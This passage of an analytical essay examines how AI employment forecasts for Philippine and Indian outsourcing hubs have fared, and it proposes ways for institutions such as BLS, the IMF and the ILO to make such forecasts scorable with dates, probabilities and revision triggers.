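Headcounts include employees who have no work. Philippine law lets employers suspend people without pay for up to six months without dismissing them, which is known as floating status. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, some of whom say that the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. Wipro reportedly did the same to about 400 people in Cebu, citing poor performance. Companies in the Philippines rarely announce layoffs, so there may be many more cases. The known cases amount to about 0.1 percent of contact-centre employment, far too few to noticeably change the total.

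The loss of entry-level jobs is probably a larger omission. Philippine colleges produce about 850,000 graduates a year. The industry added about 80,000 jobs in 2025, and IBPAP's projections imply only 30,000 in 2027. Contact centres will still recruit far more people than that to replace those who leave. But if software takes over the simple calls on which beginners learn the job, companies may want only experienced agents. Punongbayan warns that the industry could end up demanding such workers while no longer training them.

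Neither Nasscom's nor IBPAP's headline figures cover hours or pay. This is a serious gap because falling prices could hurt workers even if none of them lose their jobs. If a client cuts a contract's price by 15 percent, the contractor can automate, accept a lower profit, or freeze wages and expect each agent to take more calls. A headcount wouldn't show the wage freeze or the extra calls. IBPAP says it will pay more attention to revenue per worker, but that figure doesn't show what workers earn.

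AI can also reduce employment when companies decide not to open offices. Reporters can write about the Concentrix site, but not about a company that considered Cebu in 2025 and bought an AI system instead. Economists have to estimate this loss against a baseline, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose. Philippine outsourcing employment grew from 1.82 million to 1.9 million in 2025. That was about 70,000 jobs fewer than if it had grown at 2023's rate of 8.2 percent, but there was no shortfall compared with the average growth rate from 2016 to 2021.

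### What to look for by 2028

Employment in the hubs is higher than ever in both countries, so the view that automation would shrink them has so far been wrong about timing. Because supporters can always say that the fall is still to come, it would help to set out in advance what evidence would count for and against their view.

In the Philippines, the clearest confirmation that software is replacing offshore workers would be total industry employment below 1.85 million in 2028, with fewer than 1.68 million people in contact centres, while revenue reaches at least $43 billion. Clients would then be paying more for the work of fewer people. If revenue fell too, the industry might have lost business, and the next step would be to check whether Egypt, Colombia and other rivals had gained the jobs. Jobs moving to those countries would hurt the Philippines but wouldn't support the claim about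 software.

In India, the equivalent warning would be a workforce smaller than today's 5.95 million in March 2028 without a global recession to explain it. A continued fall in graduate recruitment, say from 180,000 to below 100,000, would be an earlier warning. So would a fall in the number of people working in foreign companies' own centres. These centres have been growing while the contractors struggled, so if they shrank too, the usual explanation for the contractors' weakness would no longer hold.

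The shrinking-hub view would be much less plausible if Philippine employment were near 2.14 million or the Indian workforce were above 6.2 million, which is what two more years at the current growth rate would give. The evidence against it would be stronger if pay had kept up with prices, since that would suggest that clients still wanted the workers and weren't keeping them only because they were cheap. By then companies will have had more than five years to use LLMs, so it would be hard to argue that they needed more time.

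The most likely results are in between. Suppose the Philippines has 1.95 million workers in 2028 and revenue of $46 billion. Revenue per worker would have risen by about 11 percent, much as IBPAP wants, but the hub would have added only 60,000 jobs in three years, fewer than it added in 2025 alone. The pessimists would have been wrong that employment would fall, but largely right that the hubs could no longer provide many new jobs.

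## What the record teaches institutions that forecast AI

Forecasts made between 2015 and 2021 tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve and overestimate the job losses it would cause. AI researchers expected software to write good essays and prove theorems later than it did, while HfS and Bank of America expected Indian jobs to disappear in an industry that grew. A forecast that combines both judgements in one number can be nearly right by accident, and when it is wrong nobody can tell which judgement to fix. Institutions that forecast AI's effects today could avoid much of this problem by forecasting the two separately, and some already do.

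### Capability, adoption and demand

HfS shared most of its method only with subscribers, so outsiders have to infer which part of its forecast for India failed. McKinsey had published the assumptions behind its forecast, so in 2023 it could correct the one that was wrong, its estimate of when machines would understand language.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has recently separated capability from adoption more clearly than most institutions. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning exercise that the IMF held in December 2025. Six groups of IMF staff and outside experts all assumed that by the early 2030s AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual tasks. Some groups then considered what would follow if regulation, public resistance and skill shortages slowed adoption. Others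 assumed fast adoption everywhere. The shared assumption about capability let people who disagreed about the technology discuss its effects without first resolving that disagreement.

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) mainly describes what AI might be able to do, in four scenarios that run from stalled to accelerating progress. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, also start from capability but then calculate the economic effects. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year.

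Combining the OECD's four paths with the IMF's two would give eight scenarios. One of them, fast progress with slow adoption, looks much like 2023 to 2026, and a government that read only one institution's scenarios might not think to plan for it.

Forecasters still pay less attention to demand. The IMF's participants expected fast adoption to bring factories back to rich countries as robots cut labour costs. The ILO raised the same possibility in 2016, but a decade of trade statistics shows no widespread return. The participants may yet be right if robots improve, but anyone repeating a forecast that has failed so far should explain what has changed.

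### Exposure published as exposure

The ILO's 89 percent figure measured what machines might be able to do, but many readers took it as the share of jobs that would disappear. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing its own exposure ratings in August 2026, it took more care over how people might interpret them.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five sources. Three are theoretical and rate what AI could do in each occupation, including the 2021 index by Felten and colleagues that ranked occupations well. The other two use records of what people ask Claude and Copilot to do. BLS ranked the occupations within each source, took separate median ranks for the theoretical and usage sources, and used an algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four groups from low to very high. BLS also listed what a category does not forecast, including job losses,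 wages, adoption and the replacement of workers.

The categories are relative, so if AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change category. The theoretical sources also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, a long time ago in this field. People choosing a career will probably read "very high" as a warning, whatever explanation appears below it.

BLS has made better use of exposure scores. Its economists used them to choose occupations for closer study, then researched each one before projecting its employment. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) includes some of the case studies. High exposure did not automatically lead to a projected loss. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*, BLS projects employment growth from 2024 to 2034 in all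 four quartiles of the exposure ranking.

The first results show that a single rating for a group of occupations is a poor guide to any one of them. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, shrank by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. The group's net loss was about 20,000 jobs, but customer service representatives alone lost 130,180, or 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald. The other 17 occupations must have gained about 110,000 jobs between them, helped by fast growth among medical secretaries.

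The IMF is less precise in its public statements than in its workshop. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put AI's eventual impact at around 40 percent of jobs worldwide, "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated". That figure includes both a nurse whose paperwork gets quicker and a translator who loses all her clients, so almost nothing that happens to them could contradict it. Georgieva also called the effect a tsunami, and listeners who combine the two remarks will get an impression much closer to the 2016 headlines than to her estimate.

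### The assumption that would reverse the conclusion

HfS never said when software might be able to hold a conversation, which was what its Philippine readers most needed to know. Baldwin and Forslid at least stated the assumption their optimism depended on.

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) show total US employment rising from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, while office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent. BLS now states plainly that these figures assume productivity will grow about as it has in the past. In the technical note, it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that.

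BLS makes a second, equally important assumption that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so the size of the labour force largely determines the projected number of jobs. If AI doubled productivity growth evenly across all industries, the projection would show more output and the same employment. BLS therefore cannot project mass unemployment from AI, however capable AI becomes, and its jobs total is not evidence that mass unemployment won't happen.

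The technical note's caveat is honest, but it gives no rate of productivity growth at which readers should stop relying on the projections. State agencies use the projections to allocate training money, and school counsellors use them to advise teenagers. Few of these people will read the note, and fewer could tell from it whether productivity in 2026 is already growing "much more rapidly".

BLS also departs from historical trends only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting shift. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* justifies this by arguing that firms take time to work new technology into their business, and the record up to 2022 mostly supports that. But this approach makes the projections late whenever change is fast. BLS had projected that employment of customer service representatives would fall 2 percent over the decade to 2029. It fell by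 more than twice that percentage in the single year to May 2025.

### Publishing the score

BLS publicly evaluates its past projections, which hardly any other jobs forecaster does. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. BLS was right 86 percent of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink, but it projected average growth of 6.5 percent, and the actual figure was 12.9 percent.

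The 86 percent is less impressive than it sounds because most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew, so a person who guessed "growth" every time would have been right about 82 percent of them. (BLS seems to have calculated its 86 percent on some other grouping, so the comparison is rough.)

BLS offers a fairer test by comparing its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps the same share of total employment. Across detailed occupations, the errors in the projected shares add up to 19.6 points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model, so a large research programme reduced the error by about 7 percent. The improvement was much larger for office and administrative support, where the BLS error was 1.44 points against 2.07 for the naive model. For 2008 to 2018, BLS found that it had correctly identified which occupations would outgrow the economy 52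 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated, by a factor of two or three, how much the mix of jobs changes. For example, it projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, and their number grew by 553 percent. Readers can adjust for an error that is consistently in the same direction.

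The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecast that 170 million jobs would appear and 92 million would disappear by 2030, a net gain of 78 million from all causes. Earlier editions also gave a number and a date, and the period covered by the 2020 edition has ended, so the Forum could publish a score for it. Nobody can check how many jobs disappeared, so the Forum would do better to forecast only the net change. Its *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) instead sets out four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI advances and how well workers' skills keep up. These can help a company plan its hiring but can't be scored.

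### Probabilities, dates and triggers

Scenario planners often avoid probabilities on purpose. Barhoumi and colleagues argue that policymakers should prepare for a wide range of futures rather than try to predict one. This is sensible because a safety net should work even if AI spreads quickly. But a finance ministry with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on preparing for the fast case, and it can't do that without some idea of whether that case has a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance. The IMF also called its slow-adoption path the "baseline", although the workshop had concluded that there was no single baseline. Many readers will take the label as a forecast.

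The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, words its questions so that events can prove the answers wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who answer questions every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that repeated a question from the first one, about AI's impact on society by 2040, to show how far the experts have changed their minds. Nobody will be able to score that question for many years, but the panel also makes nearer-term forecasts, such as how long a task AI systems will be able to complete.

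Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored even when the subject is uncertain. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25, so a panel that averages above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question.

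A forecast should also name the event that would make its author revise it. Revising on a schedule, as BLS does every year and as Barhoumi and colleagues ask the IMF to do with its scenarios, is better than nothing. McKinsey's outdated date for language understanding stood until 2023, months after ChatGPT's public release. If McKinsey had written in 2017 that it would redo its estimates as soon as software could hold an ordinary conversation, its clients would have known in late 2022 that the old figures were out of date.

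### The 2016 headline, rewritten

To turn its "89 percent of call-centre workers at high risk" into a forecast, the ILO would have needed a published count, a date, and separate estimates for each part of the jobs identity. The probabilities and shares below are invented, but forecasters could have based real ones on evidence such as the AI researchers' median forecast of 2024 for automating telephone banking.

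| Part of the forecast | What it could have said in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Philippine contact-centre and business-process workers at the end of 2026, from 1 million in 2016 | About 1.73 million, on the industry's projection |
| Capability | 50% chance that software can do 60% of the work; otherwise it can do 20% | Conversational software arrived by about 2023; nobody has measured the share |
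| Adoption | Firms use it for a quarter of the work it can do | Not measured |
| Demand | Up 63% (5% a year) | Up at least 73% |
| Chance of fewer workers than in 2016 | 10% | There are more |

If the software arrives, automation saves 60 percent × 25 percent, or 15 percent of the labour, and the industry ends with 1 million × 1.63 × 0.85 = 1.39 million workers. If it doesn't arrive, the saving is 5 percent and the industry has 1.55 million. The average of the two is 1.47 million. The ILO could instead have announced that call centres would probably employ about 1.47 million people by 2026, roughly 160,000 fewer than without automation.

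The forecast would have been about 15 percent too low, and the table shows that one source of the error was its demand estimate, which is where a correction would start. Employment rose by 73 percent, so demand must have risen by at least that much, even if automation saved no labour.

The 10 percent chance that the industry would shrink would have received a Brier score of 0.01. A reader who took the 89 percent as that chance would have scored 0.79. One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but forty such questions across several countries would begin to give a useful measure of it.

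The rewritten version also needs a trigger for revision. For example, the ILO could commit to revising it once a product on general sale resolved ordinary calls as well as a trained agent. That would have required a new estimate for the capability row some time in the past few years, when there was still no warning in the employment figures because they were rising.

### Forecasts that change the future

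Some people publish alarming forecasts to prevent what they describe. If the warning works, the forecast will look wrong, so it seems unfair to score it.

The remedy is to make the forecast conditional on policy. The IMF's groups first worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, then discussed what governments might do. Those are separate forecasts, and only the one whose condition came true needs to be scored. The condition has to be specific, because a forecaster who writes "unless policy responds" can nearly always find some policy response to excuse a miss.

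Contact centres and business processing supplied nearly all of the Philippine industry's growth up to 2021, so a shift of workers out of phone work does not explain why the 2016 warnings about the country were wrong.

A job forecast can also cause the result it predicts. If BLS projects that an occupation will decline, students may avoid it, and the number of workers will fall even if software replaces none of them. Pay data can help distinguish the two causes, because a shortage of workers should raise pay.

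### Forecasts from slower years

A stronger complaint is that the whole record comes from a period of weaker AI, so it can't help forecast the effects of systems that might do nearly everything an office worker does. BLS concedes that its own methods have this limit.

The complaint is right about adoption rates. The speed at which firms adopted robotic process automation in 2017 is not a sound basis for predicting how fast they will adopt AI agents in 2027, because the older programs needed consultants to install them. A capable enough agent might do much of its own installation, which no earlier office technology could.

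AI capability advanced quickly after 2022, yet employment in the hubs kept rising for more than three years after LLMs reached the public. Forecasters who had inferred job losses directly from what software could do were too early. This is one case involving limited software, so it should shift a forecaster's opinion moderately.

Faster progress also makes some of the lessons easier to follow, because a forecast about next year's AI can be checked next year. BLS had to wait until 2026 to evaluate its projection for 2014 to 2024. If BLS published the path it expected for each occupation as well as the end point, users could notice a departure after one or two years instead of ten.

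### The dispute of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published sharply different views of what AI will do next. One was the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The update defines this as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

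In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

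The AI Futures Project follows the lessons above on dates, probabilities and conditions, and it also publishes its failures. In August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it felt "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts. Three months later, it reported that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up in AI progress that the group now thinks has happened.

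That speed-up is an estimate. METR, which tests AI systems, judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the factor would be only about 1.2, and the August model's error would be much smaller.

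Another weakness is that the group's revisions have kept moving its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August dates were slightly earlier again, and the November ones much earlier. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be as likely to revise in one direction as the other, so the pattern may mean that the group has been reacting too slowly, though three revisions is a small number. It is also hard to observe when a superhuman researcher exists, because the definition depends on a choice that no company will face.

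The main thesis of Kapoor and colleagues is harder to score because it has no date and no number. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds to the thesis unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, breaks the pattern. But he also argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, so it isn't clear what evidence would make him give up the part about jobs. The group plans to test AI agents repeatedly on open-ended research, and in its first results expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. These tests measure capability, but the thesis is about organisations.

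The two positions are partly about different terms in the jobs identity. If the AI Futures Project is right that software will be able to do all of a call centre's work by the end of 2027, the share of labour saved will equal the share of work for which firms use the software. If that share reaches 25 percent, demand has to grow by a third to keep employment level, which takes about six years at 5 percent a year. A hub would therefore keep its jobs if its clients took six years to reach 25 percent, but would lose about 17 percent of them if they took two. Forecasters who agree completely on capability can still disagree about jobs if they expect clients to adopt the software at different speeds.

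Surveys disagree on whether people's economic expectations differ more because of how capable they think AI will become or because of what they think capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It found that the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found a large gap in the capabilities they expected. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Yet people who expected AI to do more of their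 job also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups. Experts who have thought about economics for years may have more ways to disagree about it than the public does.

Forecasters have mostly predicted that AI would gain language and mathematics capabilities later than it did, so the AI Futures Project's dates deserve to be taken more seriously than they would have been in 2021. Those who inferred job losses from AI's capabilities have mostly expected the losses too early, which favours Kapoor and colleagues for at least the next couple of years. Beyond that the record is a weak guide, because an AI that could do all office work could also do the planning, purchasing and retraining that now make adoption slow.

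American office and administrative work would make a fair test. BLS projects that this group of about 19 million jobs will lose 752,100 of them, or 4 percent, which is less than 1 percent every two years. If AI able to do all white-collar work exists by the end of 2027, a loss of under 5 percent of the group's jobs two years later would mean that organisations are limiting the pace of change. A loss of more than 15 percent would mean that AI's capability had largely overcome the obstacles. Both sides could assign probabilities to those outcomes now. The monthly expert panel, founded by a paper Narayanan co-wrote, already covers adoption and would be a natural place to record them.
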